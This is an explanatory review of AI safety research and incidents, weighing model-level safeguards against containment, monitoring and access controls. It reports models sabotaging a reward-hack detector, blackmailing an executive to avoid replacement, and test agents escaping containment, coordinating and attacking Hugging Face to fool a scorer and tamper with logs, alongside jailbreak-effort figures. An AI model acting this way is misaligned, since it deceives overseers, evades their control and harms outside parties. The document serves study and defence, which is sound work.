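In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues showed that training a model on one narrow task can make it misaligned on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. Then they asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as recommending dangerous acts or saying that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, about 6% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned.

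As a control, Betley and colleagues trained another copy on the same flawed code, but with the user asking for it to teach a class on computer security. That copy didn't become misaligned, so the flawed code can't have been enough by itself. The assistant's deception of the user seems to have mattered. A third version learned to write flawed code only after a trigger phrase, and its misalignment also appeared only after that phrase, so anyone who tested it without knowing the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

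These results support the defenders, because the tendency was in the weights and appeared in contexts far from the task that produced it. But it came from fine-tuning, so someone who modifies the model downstream could also create such a hazard without the original developer seeing it.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied something closer to ordinary training. Reward hacking means earning the reward for a task by a trick, such as making a program's tests report success when the program doesn't work. They gave a model documents describing such tricks, then rewarded it for solving programming tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to do worse on tests unrelated to cheating at programming. When they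 asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Standard safety training then made it behave well in conversation, but much of the misalignment remained when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself.

As one remedy, the researchers added a line to the training prompts telling the model that cheating was acceptable there. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its misalignment on the other tests fell by 75–90%. The logic resembles that of the security class, since a model with permission to cheat isn't learning to betray anyone. This is strong evidence of leverage at the model, because one added line had a large effect and only whoever runs the training can add it.

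The experiment was partly artificial, because the researchers taught the model the tricks and picked tasks where those tricks would work. The remedy also did not reduce the cheating, which matters more for an agent that can reach other people's computers than for a programming exercise.

### Staged scenarios

Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025), also working with Anthropic, tested 16 models from several developers in *Agentic Misalignment*. In the best-known scenario, a model manages email for an invented company and reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Explicitly telling the models not to do such things reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it. The models didn't misbehave when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict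 between the model's goal and the company's.

When the researchers had Claude Opus 4 consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it wasn't. This counts against the idea that the model was only playing along with an obviously staged scenario. Small changes also made such a large difference to the blackmail rate that the 96% figure is nearly useless as a forecast. The researchers had deliberately closed off most of the model's other options, and they knew of no such case in real use.

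In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) criticised this kind of research by comparing it to earlier work on ape language. In the 1970s, several teams reported that apes had learned sign language. Much of the evidence was striking anecdotes, interpreted by people who were fond of the animals, and when others looked at the recordings carefully, they found support only for weaker claims. Summerfield and colleagues argued that researchers studying AI scheming likewise relied on too many anecdotes, used too few control conditions, had no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and assumed their conclusion by using words like "wants".

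The criticism applies less to Betley and colleagues, who had good controls and measured answers without needing to say what the model wanted. The blackmail study also had controls, but its scenario was so contrived that the study shows only that such behaviour is possible. To find out whether it happens without staging, someone has to look at ordinary work inside the companies.

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that METR documented 44 incidents of agents cheating, overreaching or deceiving the people they worked for. METR (2026) grades incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond its bounds and by what it did to avoid detection. The incidents show that agents misbehave outside test scenarios set in invented companies, but not how often,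 since the agents also did a huge amount of work without incident.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two models could carry out cyberattacks. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, and the other was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. In the test, ExploitGym, a model is given software with a known flaw and has to exploit it. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and ran the agents in an environment meant to keep them away from the internet and one another.

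The agents got past both barriers. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI found signs on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and disclosed this the next day.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unofficial message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

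Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Within hours they had worked out the answers another way, but from reading about the test they concluded that an automated scorer would check their methods and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how to fool this scorer. METR understands that OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had.

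A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) in July that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. The agents' written reasoning doesn't support Fortune's further suggestion that the models may not have thought of what they were doing as cheating. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, then joined because it might help the other agents. At least 20% also showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. In the cases METR saw, the agents meant to deceive the scorer rather than people.

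METR acknowledges weaknesses in its findings. The records were so long that it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of them. METR can't rule out that the model gave a misleading account. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential details, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost this way, except where its report notes otherwise.

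### A disposition or a badly run test?

One reading is that training had made the models inclined to break rules when a task is hard. OpenAI's review of earlier training records supports this, finding that cheating had increased over the runs that contributed to the incident. In one case, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the page had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator's rights over the computer and changed the time. It received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more frequent in one of the runs. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common, but the more serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply.

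OpenAI nevertheless describes the incident as an outlier produced by a rare combination of events. But several of its own researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May.

On the other reading, OpenAI ran a bad test in a leaky environment and ignored the warnings. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also gave some agents far more room to keep working than its products allow, and the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to end up on the board.

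Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents accessing the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, investigators discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the next day agents were communicating again. The incident responders hadn't understood what the messages meant.

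Kroll and colleagues would find this incident familiar. Their paper, published the same month, doesn't discuss it, but they recall Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster. People scattered across NASA and its contractors knew that a rubber seal could fail in the cold, but the organisation had gradually come to treat such warning signs as normal. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". Kroll and colleagues regard alignment as a requirement on one component, and would look for the causes of an accident in how teams share bad news and who has the authority to stop work.

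### What would separate the two readings

Each reading predicts different results if somebody changes one thing and keeps the rest the same.

| Comparison | If training is mainly responsible | If the test and its setting are mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, with solvable tasks only | It still often breaks out of bounds | It rarely does |
| Other equally capable models, in the same flawed test | Most stay within bounds | Most behave the same way |
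| Early and late versions from one training run, in the same test | The late version is much worse | The two are alike |
| A version that never earned rewards for going out of bounds | The behaviour mostly disappears | The behaviour remains |

Some of this evidence exists. The 93% figure suggests that agents with solvable tasks were much less involved with the board, which favours the second reading. The rise during training favours the first, though the setting changed over the same months. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement shows that more than one model could behave this way, but nobody can compare the models' rates without knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI started. METR's investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training, and METR couldn't run the research model because OpenAI had locked it away. That was a sensible precaution, but it keeps outsiders from making the most useful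 comparisons.

In one relevant experiment, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task during ExploitGym, then added the scaffold and system prompt that it uses in its products. In preliminary results, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. The weights hadn't changed, so critics can fairly cite this as a downstream measure that works extremely well. Defenders can answer that the weights must have contained something for the prompt to suppress.

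A hundredfold fall may also be less reassuring than it sounds. If 20,000 agents are running and 5% go out of bounds, a hundredfold fall would cut the number from 1,000 to ten. In July, more than 50 agents joined the main board within a few hours of one agent's first message. Agents with the better prompt would be less likely to join, but a company that runs enough of them can't rely on a low rate alone.

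I think the two readings are less opposed than they look. OpenAI mentions that it trained the research model while agents had an unofficial message board and unintended access to the internet. Poor containment in the spring therefore gave the model chances to practise the behaviour it showed in July, and sometimes to earn rewards for it. This organisational failure may have trained the behaviour into the model's weights. If so, fixing the organisation wouldn't be enough to fix the model, and any copy of the model would have the same problem.

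OpenAI's plan of action reflects both readings. Its four parts are containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. Only the alignment part changes the model, through better training data, rewards that discourage misbehaviour, and set points at which staff must intervene in a training run. The developer is also responsible for the other three, but they operate outside the weights. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running then.

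Training the behaviour away may be difficult because it is close to behaviour that OpenAI wants. A model that keeps trying when a task is hard is more useful than one that gives up, and finding a shortcut is often good work. OpenAI admits that the boundary is hard to draw during training. An automatic grader should reward an agent that finds an unexpected way to speed up a program but not one that copies the answer, yet it may detect only that both programs work.

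### Misalignment that begins in use

So far the question has been whether a model had a tendency before it was deployed. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes how misalignment could also arise and spread during deployment, while the weights stay the same. A model may start out largely benign and pass its tests honestly, then take on a dangerous aim during an unusual task. It might pass this aim on to other copies, for instance through files they all read.

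Redwood cites a similar case in which xAI's chatbot, Grok, often called itself "MechaHitler" on X for a time. Its posts were public, and later copies of Grok could read them. Redwood considers a serious version quite unlikely with current models, because they are still poor at long-term planning and at avoiding notice. But it expects the risk to grow soon, perhaps beyond that of misalignment that comes directly from training, since a model wouldn't have to deceive its testers beforehand.

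A misaligned aim is hard to catch in testing if it is rare. If a model adopts one in 1 out of 100,000 tasks, a developer that tests it on 10,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of seeing this even once. If customers then give the model 10 million tasks a day, it will happen about 100 times a day, not counting any cases caused by the aim spreading.

Being open to bad influence is itself a property of the model, as defenders can point out, and better training could reduce it. Redwood suggests giving models a more stable character. But a developer would have to know which situations bring the problem out, and nobody can assess in advance all the settings where those situations might occur. Redwood also recommends repeated audits and tighter controls while the model is in use. Of the reports it reviewed from five companies, only Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos discussed the danger explicitly,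 and that report's overall conclusions didn't mention it.

The July incident was a milder example of such spreading. OpenAI lists messages from other agents among the causes, because those messages drew agents away from their assigned goals. Some of those agents might have stayed within bounds if they had never found the board.

### Which system has to be safe?

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised its clarity and openness, but report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that they couldn't tell what it covered. "AI model" might have meant the language model alone, or also its scaffolding, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. "Internal deployment" might have meant a few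 research teams or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android.

This matters because the safety case rested on the idea that a misaligned model would need awareness of its situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans. The reviewers replied by citing two accidents that involved neither stealth nor AI. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after installing faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Each accident began with a single change that passed ordinary checks. A model with the same access could do similar damage through misalignment or a mistake, and the organisation decides what access the model has.

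The attack on Hugging Face did far less harm than either accident, but it supports the same conclusion. The agents were quite open in their written reasoning about what they were doing. They didn't need to be especially stealthy, because for several days nobody reading the alerts understood them.

So a tendency can be in the weights, while how much harm it does depends on tools, permissions and supervision. Deployers and developers' own security staff can greatly reduce that harm without touching the model. The defenders' claim that safety at the model is necessary holds only if there is some misalignment that outside measures can't reliably contain. July's events make this more plausible than any staged scenario did, since OpenAI had designed the environment to contain its agents and had already repaired it once. But they don't settle the matter, because the containment was poor by the standards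 OpenAI has since adopted.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This was an upstream decision, made once by one company before any customer had the model, so no hospital or bank had to discover the problem for itself.

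The decision was only as reliable as the behavioural tests behind it. A model can look worse in tests than it would in a product if the testers leave out the product's system prompt, and better if they leave out the kind of task that triggers the bad behaviour. If OpenAI was too cautious, it lost some months of sales. Wrongly releasing the model would have been worse, because it would have put the same tendency into thousands of organisations at once.

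Shelving a release also leaves the model's weights unchanged. If OpenAI's staff keep using or testing the model, the dangers that METR described in January 2025 remain, and everyone else relies on the company's own containment for protection.

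## What can a developer do about misuse that depends on context?

When a model misbehaves by itself, its developer can at least look for the cause in the model, but misuse is caused by a person, about whom the developer may know very little. Suppose someone asks a model which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might need the answer, and so might someone who wants to build a virus that evades the immune system.

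*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) shows that the content of a request, like that of a phishing email, may not reveal its purpose. An attacker can also split a question that a model would refuse, such as how to modify a virus to avoid immune detection, into a series of ordinary technical questions. The model could ask users why they want to know, but an attacker can lie.

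The critics' argument for putting most defences outside the model is strongest for misuse that depends on context. How far they are right depends on the kind of misuse and on whether the developer has any information beyond the text of the request.

### From ability to harm

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) divides misuse into steps called the misuse chain. Someone first acquires the necessary abilities, from AI and elsewhere, and carries out the misuse. The harm then reaches people, for example through an email they open. Others then respond, for instance by prosecuting the attacker. Governments and companies can therefore restrict abilities, limit the harm, or improve the response.

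*Frontier AI Regulation*, which also had Anderljung as lead author, proposed safety standards for the developers of leading models. Yet he and Hazell say it may generally be better to act later in the chain, because whoever acts later can see more, including what the person produced and how they used it. They cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would encounter 300 times as much spam if companies didn't invest in anti-spam technology. Email providers reduced spam without restricting anyone's ability to write.

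An early measure can also make later ones work better without blocking anything. For example, a developer can add invisible watermarks to a model's images so that social media companies can recognise them, or keep a log that lets police trace an output to an account. Anderljung and Hazell like such measures because honest users hardly notice them.

### Weighing misuse against use

Nearly every restriction on misuse also hinders some honest use, which Anderljung and Hazell call the misuse-use tradeoff. They suggest estimating it by multiplying two ratios:

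- value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (effect on each misuse caught ÷ effect on each use caught)

The product is the harm a restriction prevents for each unit of benefit it destroys, so a restriction is worthwhile if the product is above 1. (One sentence in their paper defines the targetedness ratio the other way up, but their formula needs it this way.)

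Suppose people ask a model for a million honest emails and 1,000 phishing emails a day. An honest email is worth $1 to its writer, and a phishing email does $50 of harm on average. The value ratio, total harm divided by total benefit, is 0.001 × 50 = 0.05. A filter that can't tell the two kinds of email apart blocks the same share of each, so its targetedness ratio is 1 and the product of the two ratios is 0.05. It would destroy $20 of benefit for every $1 of harm it prevented. To break even, it would have to be 20 times as likely to block a phishing email as an honest one.

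Now suppose one in a million requests about advanced virology comes from someone planning an attack. Answering an honest request is worth $100. Answering the attacker adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an outbreak that costs $10 trillion, so the expected harm is $1 billion. The value ratio is 10, and refusing everyone would be worthwhile even though 999,999 of every million people refused were honest.

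The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the probability of an outbreak well enough to replace them with real ones. The virology example also assumes that a refusal stops the attacker, but the attacker may be able to get the same help from a textbook.

### Why phishing, biology and hacking call for different answers

Anderljung and Hazell think that restricting an ability is more likely to be justified when measures later in the chain don't work well enough, the harm is large, and the restriction has little effect on honest use. They apply this reasoning to toxic chemicals, harmful images and phishing aimed at particular people. It extends naturally to pathogens and attacks on software.

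| | Phishing | Biological weapons | Attacks on software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do later defences work? | Fairly well | Poorly, once a disease is spreading | Well, if the repair arrives before the attacker |
| How large is the harm? | Usually limited for each message | Possibly catastrophic | Anything from a nuisance to a hospital shutdown |
| Can a restriction spare honest users? | Hardly, if it relies on the text | Fairly well, since few people need advanced virology | Hardly, if it relies on the text, because defenders ask the same questions |
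| What seems justified? | Watching accounts for suspicious patterns | Restricting the ability | Giving defenders the ability first |

Anderljung and Hazell largely agree with the critics about phishing, and add that a determined attacker could retrain a model to write the emails anyway. They still want developers to keep powerful language models on their own servers, log suspicious requests, and investigate users who keep making them.

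Their chemical example supports a stricter policy. In 2021 two researchers took drug discovery software that normally penalised toxic molecules and reversed the penalty. Running on a 2015 MacBook, it listed more than 40,000 toxins in a few hours, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Defending everyone against an unknown poison is extremely hard, so Anderljung and Hazell would put such software behind an API that withholds the most toxic results from people without approval. Even here, they think measures outside AI probably matter more, such as custom chemical manufacturers screening their orders.

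Software attacks fall between these two cases. A request to find flaws in a company's network could come from an attacker or from the company's own security staff, so refusing it hinders defenders as well as attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI safety is not a model property* that security experts have generally concluded it is better for everyone to have offensive tools than for only attackers to have them. But a flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it, which is a reason to let defenders start early.

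### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A developer can remove documents on a dangerous subject before training begins, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pre-training documents. In the last part of training, a less strict version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the list would have removed. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

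The researchers then asked the models about biology that is harmless in itself but close to what an attacker would need. When the questions didn't show the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. These models lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects.

The filtered models' resistance to fine-tuning is more impressive. Protections that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training, and often sooner. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, as a company might do with its own documents. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a competing protection that trains a model to scramble its own processing of a dangerous subject, but it didn't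 bring back the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

Each ten-thousand-step attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would cost about $136 at an assumed $4 per chip per hour. The experiment therefore shows that a filtered model can resist someone with a small budget. It doesn't show what a well-funded group could do, or how quickly a much larger model would learn the missing subject.

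The filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the missing knowledge. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of the protections withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for the passage could read it without the model. That is true of a fact, but less true of a difficult paper that a novice would need someone to explain.

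On a hosted model, the same weakness can be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer could keep the dangerous knowledge in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users. A vaccine laboratory would then get a model with virology knowledge, and everyone else would get the same model without it. The developer would be controlling who gets the knowledge outside the model's weights.

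Filtering suits some subjects much better than others. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, say that it seems to work better against complex harmful behaviour, such as helping with weapons, than against simple behaviour, such as writing offensive text. They also warn that developers can't easily be sure they have found every harmful document in a very large dataset. Coding skills are useful to honest programmers as well as to hackers, so a developer can't filter out the knowledge behind cyberattacks without making its model worse at coding, which is one of the things customers most want.

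How long the protection from filtering lasts may also depend on the kind of model. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on open-weight models that work with proteins instead of language. Filtering their training data was effective and selective, but the protection didn't necessarily last after fine-tuning.

### Refusals and filters

Most developers leave general biology and programming in the training data and try to control how the model uses them. They do this with refusal training, which changes the model's weights, and with filters that run outside the model. Testers tend to measure the two together, because an attacker has to get past both.

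A jailbreak is universal if it works on a wide range of forbidden requests, and finding one is a much better test than getting a single bad answer. The measurements below show how much effort testers needed.

| Tester | What the tester attacked | Effort to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | A leading model's protections against biological misuse | 10 minutes |
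| UK AI Security Institute | The same kind of protections in a leading model released six months later | Over 7 hours |
| UK AI Security Institute | GPT-5.5's protections against cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| FAR.AI | Grok 4.5, in every field tested | $58 |
| FAR.AI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| FAR.AI | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; an estimated $14,000 or more |

The first two results come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. By then the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. But a fortyfold increase in the effort required within six months is real progress, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did. The six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its protections, but a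 configuration problem kept the institute from confirming how well the final version worked.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates what an attacker with little expertise would have to spend using FAR.AI's automated tools. Against Grok 4.5, a jailbreak for cyberattacks alone cost $24. A skilled person could probably do better than these figures suggest, and FAR.AI doesn't certify the two strongest models as secure. Its results also can't be converted into the institute's figures in hours, because the testers used different attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol may be much better protected than GPT-5.5, or experts might break it too if given a day.

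A developer can protect a model much better against some kinds of misuse than others. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute described a model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. He said models have become harder to jailbreak mainly because companies invested in particular protections, such as extra training and separate classifiers, and that greater intelligence contributed little. In data from a public competition, models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

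Context helps to explain the unevenness. The institute notes that misuse may be easier to block without annoying legitimate users when it resembles few legitimate uses. A filter for weapons-related virology can be strict in a way that one for all of programming can't. In Anderljung and Hazell's example, a word filter on requests for pictures might allow "a horse lying on its side in a puddle of red liquid" but reject an innocent request that mentions breaststroke.

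All these tests also leave out the attacker Wybitul worries about. The testers tried to get answers that the companies had forbidden. Someone who splits a project into innocent questions doesn't need a forbidden answer, so even a model that nobody could jailbreak might help him. A developer has a better chance of noticing the pattern if it examines all the requests from his account together, which again happens outside the model.

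### Checking who is asking

Wybitul proposes that developers rely on facts that are harder to fake, instead of guessing a user's purpose from what the user writes. The developer would sort subjects into risk categories and publish the credentials a user needs to get answers in each. A classifier would identify the category of the model's answer, and the system would check whether the user has the right credentials.

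Wybitul would start with two categories of requests. Everyday questions and ordinary programming would need no verification. Users asking about advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis or advanced cybersecurity would have to prove that they belong to a suitable institution, with an official email address and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for it. An outside company could do the checking. The developer would still refuse clearly harmful requests from anyone, and would keep records of what verified users asked.

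A virology institute that asked the antibody question would then get an answer, while an anonymous account would be asked for credentials. Splitting the larger question into parts wouldn't help the anonymous user, because each part would still fall under advanced virology.

Verification improves the targetedness ratio in the misuse-use tradeoff. If 90% of the honest people in the earlier virology example can prove who they are, requiring verification would lose a tenth as much benefit as refusing everyone, and would still stop every attacker without credentials.

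The credential check is outside the model, but Wybitul wants to build the classifier into it. Small sections of the network would learn the risky subjects separately, and the system would detect when those sections activate. An ordinary classifier may be less capable than the model it monitors, so an attacker can sometimes hide a request in a code that only the larger model can decode. A classifier inside the model shouldn't have this weakness. The idea is theoretical so far, because researchers have demonstrated the underlying method only in smaller models.

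An institution's name is also only partial evidence of a good purpose. A verified scientist may be malicious, or a thief may use her account. A student at a poor university or an independent security researcher may be honest but have nobody to vouch for them. Wybitul acknowledges the harm to privacy and fair access, and thinks better verification methods can reduce it. The word "solve" in the title is too strong, because a developer can know who is asking without knowing why.

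### Releasing the strongest abilities to a few

Anthropic and OpenAI have both done a version of this to guard against cyberattacks. Anthropic released one model as both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a few testers. Each company could therefore make different decisions about the same request without training two models.

The benefit of a tiered release depends on how long other people have to wait for the same ability. The UK AI Security Institute calls this wait, during which defenders can prepare, an "adaptation buffer". This buffer is often short. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a small group, and OpenAI later released GPT-5.5 to the public. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish, and GPT-5.5 was the second. The institute published its results for the two models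 within about six weeks of each other.

The Decoder took this as a sign that Anthropic needn't have held Mythos back. That conclusion seems hasty, because Anthropic couldn't know for certain what a rival would release or when, and several weeks may be enough to repair some serious flaws. But a company that acts alone in restricting a model can't control how long the restriction will matter.

Open-weight models also limit what a developer can do. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, so defenders now have less time to prepare.

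Restricting access to a specialised tool may achieve less if an ordinary model can rebuild it. For this reason, the institute reported in October 2026 on whether AI coding agents could re-create published biological tools from limited information. If they can, a developer would also have to restrict coding agents, which many honest programmers use.

Verifying users also doesn't stop a model from going beyond what its user asked. In the institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Even a trustworthy tester could cause an accident if the model is badly contained.

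### How much do models add to the danger from biology?

The case for restricting a model's help with biology assumes that the model would help an attacker substantially more than other sources could. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted this in 2024. They criticised an OpenAI study that compared people using a language model with people using the internet, because a few hours of finding information is only a small part of making a weapon. A better test would measure whether a model helps people do the laboratory work.

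Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of this kind in February 2026, with 153 novices and models from mid-2025. Novices with access to the models did not do significantly better on the main measure than those without. This is the best evidence so far for the critics' view that practical skill protects us more than secrecy does.

The trial is weaker evidence that models are harmless. A trial of 153 people can easily miss an effect if few of them succeed. If 4 of 76 novices completed a difficult procedure without a model, and having one doubled the rate, to 8 of 77, the real effect would be large, but a difference of four people would fall well short of statistical significance. The trial also studied novices, so it provides little evidence about trained biologists who lack one particular skill. Models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025, and no similar trial has yet tested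 the models of 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute's own studies suggest the opposite. In one, people without a scientific background wrote instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of producing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading models as for those who had only the internet (95% range roughly 2.8 to 7.9). An odds ratio exaggerates the difference in success rates when success is common. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, this ratio would mean that about 54% of the group using models had, which is 2.7 times the rate.

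Someone with a feasible plan still has to make the virus. The institute says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had a language model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But its 2025 report gives few details, and the people who asked the most questions may also have been the most determined.

These findings are consistent if models had become good at explaining and planning by 2025 but gave novices only limited help with hands-on work. The institute also found that models were better than experts at advising on failed experiments, including from photographs, so hands-on work may be becoming less of a barrier.

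The tradeoff depends heavily on how much extra help the model gives an attacker. In the invented virology example, refusing everyone had a product of 10 because a refusal removed all of the expected harm. If an attacker can get nearly the same help elsewhere, a refusal might remove only 1% of that harm. The product would then fall to 0.1, and refusing everyone would do ten times as much harm as good. Verification that spares 90% of honest users would bring the product back to 1, the break-even point. Uncertainty about marginal risk is therefore a reason to prefer restrictions that put little burden on honest people, and to keep measuring that risk as models improve.

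### Which tools work when the developer doesn't host the model?

The most useful tools against misuse that depends on context are those that give the developer information about the user, and all of them are outside the model's weights.

| Tool | Where it operates | What it can use to judge a request | Does it protect a downloaded copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Weights | Nothing; the knowledge is missing for everyone | Yes, until someone supplies the knowledge |
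| Refusal training | Weights | What the user writes | Only until someone removes it, which is cheap |
| Filters on requests and answers | Developer's servers | Mostly what the user writes | No |
| Monitoring of accounts | Developer's servers | Many requests from one user | No |
| Verified access | Developer's servers | Who the user is | No |

This supports the defenders in one respect, because the developer can do a good deal about misuse even when a single request reveals nothing, and can do it once for all the products that run on its servers. But it supports safeguards the developer runs around the model much more than changes to the model's weights. Narayanan and Kapoor already favoured monitoring accounts, so the two sides disagree less about these tools than the dispute over "model-level" safety suggests.

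Some changes to the weights still help. Leaving out rare and dangerous knowledge is worth the loss if few honest people need it, particularly in a model that its developer plans to publish. Refusals also stop people who ask openly and give up easily, but they do little against someone prepared to alter a downloaded copy. Bengio and colleagues report that methods for making models "unlearn" a subject after training can be undone with fewer than 100 examples. Anderljung and Hazell recall that users could switch off the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code.

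Child sexual abuse imagery, one of the critics' exceptions, shows how serious this weakness is. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making it, according to Bengio and colleagues. If a protection in the weights can fail on requests that should always be refused, it is unlikely to stop a downloaded model from helping with a request that is usually innocent.

Defences at the target have to deal with any misuse the developer doesn't stop. Once a flaw is repaired, attackers can't exploit it, whichever model they use. In biology, a laboratory supplier can refuse a suspicious order even if the buyer got perfect instructions. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay added that better ventilation in buildings and better preparation for pandemics would be worth paying for even for protection against the viruses we already have.

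## What does acting at the model leave untouched?

Better ventilation protects people from a virus whether or not an AI model helped someone make it. Some harms from AI involve neither an attacker nor a faulty model. Suppose a bank replaces half its junior staff with AI agents that do the work well, follow instructions and refuse improper requests. The people who lost their jobs are worse off, and retraining the model could help them only if it made the model worse at banking.

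Many researchers who work on models accept that such harms exist. They disagree with critics and with one another about how serious the harms could become and whether changing models could prevent any of them.

### Harm from machines that work as intended

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to the habit of sorting AI's dangers into misuse and accidents. Both categories concern the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the technology or a system fails. They wanted analysts to look further back, at how a technology changes the choices people face, and they called the dangers that arise this way structural.

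One of their examples is the First World War. European armies depended on railways with interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this pressure helped turn a crisis into a huge war, even though many of the decisions behind it were defensive. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but if that interpretation is right, the trains contributed to the war while running as their designers intended.

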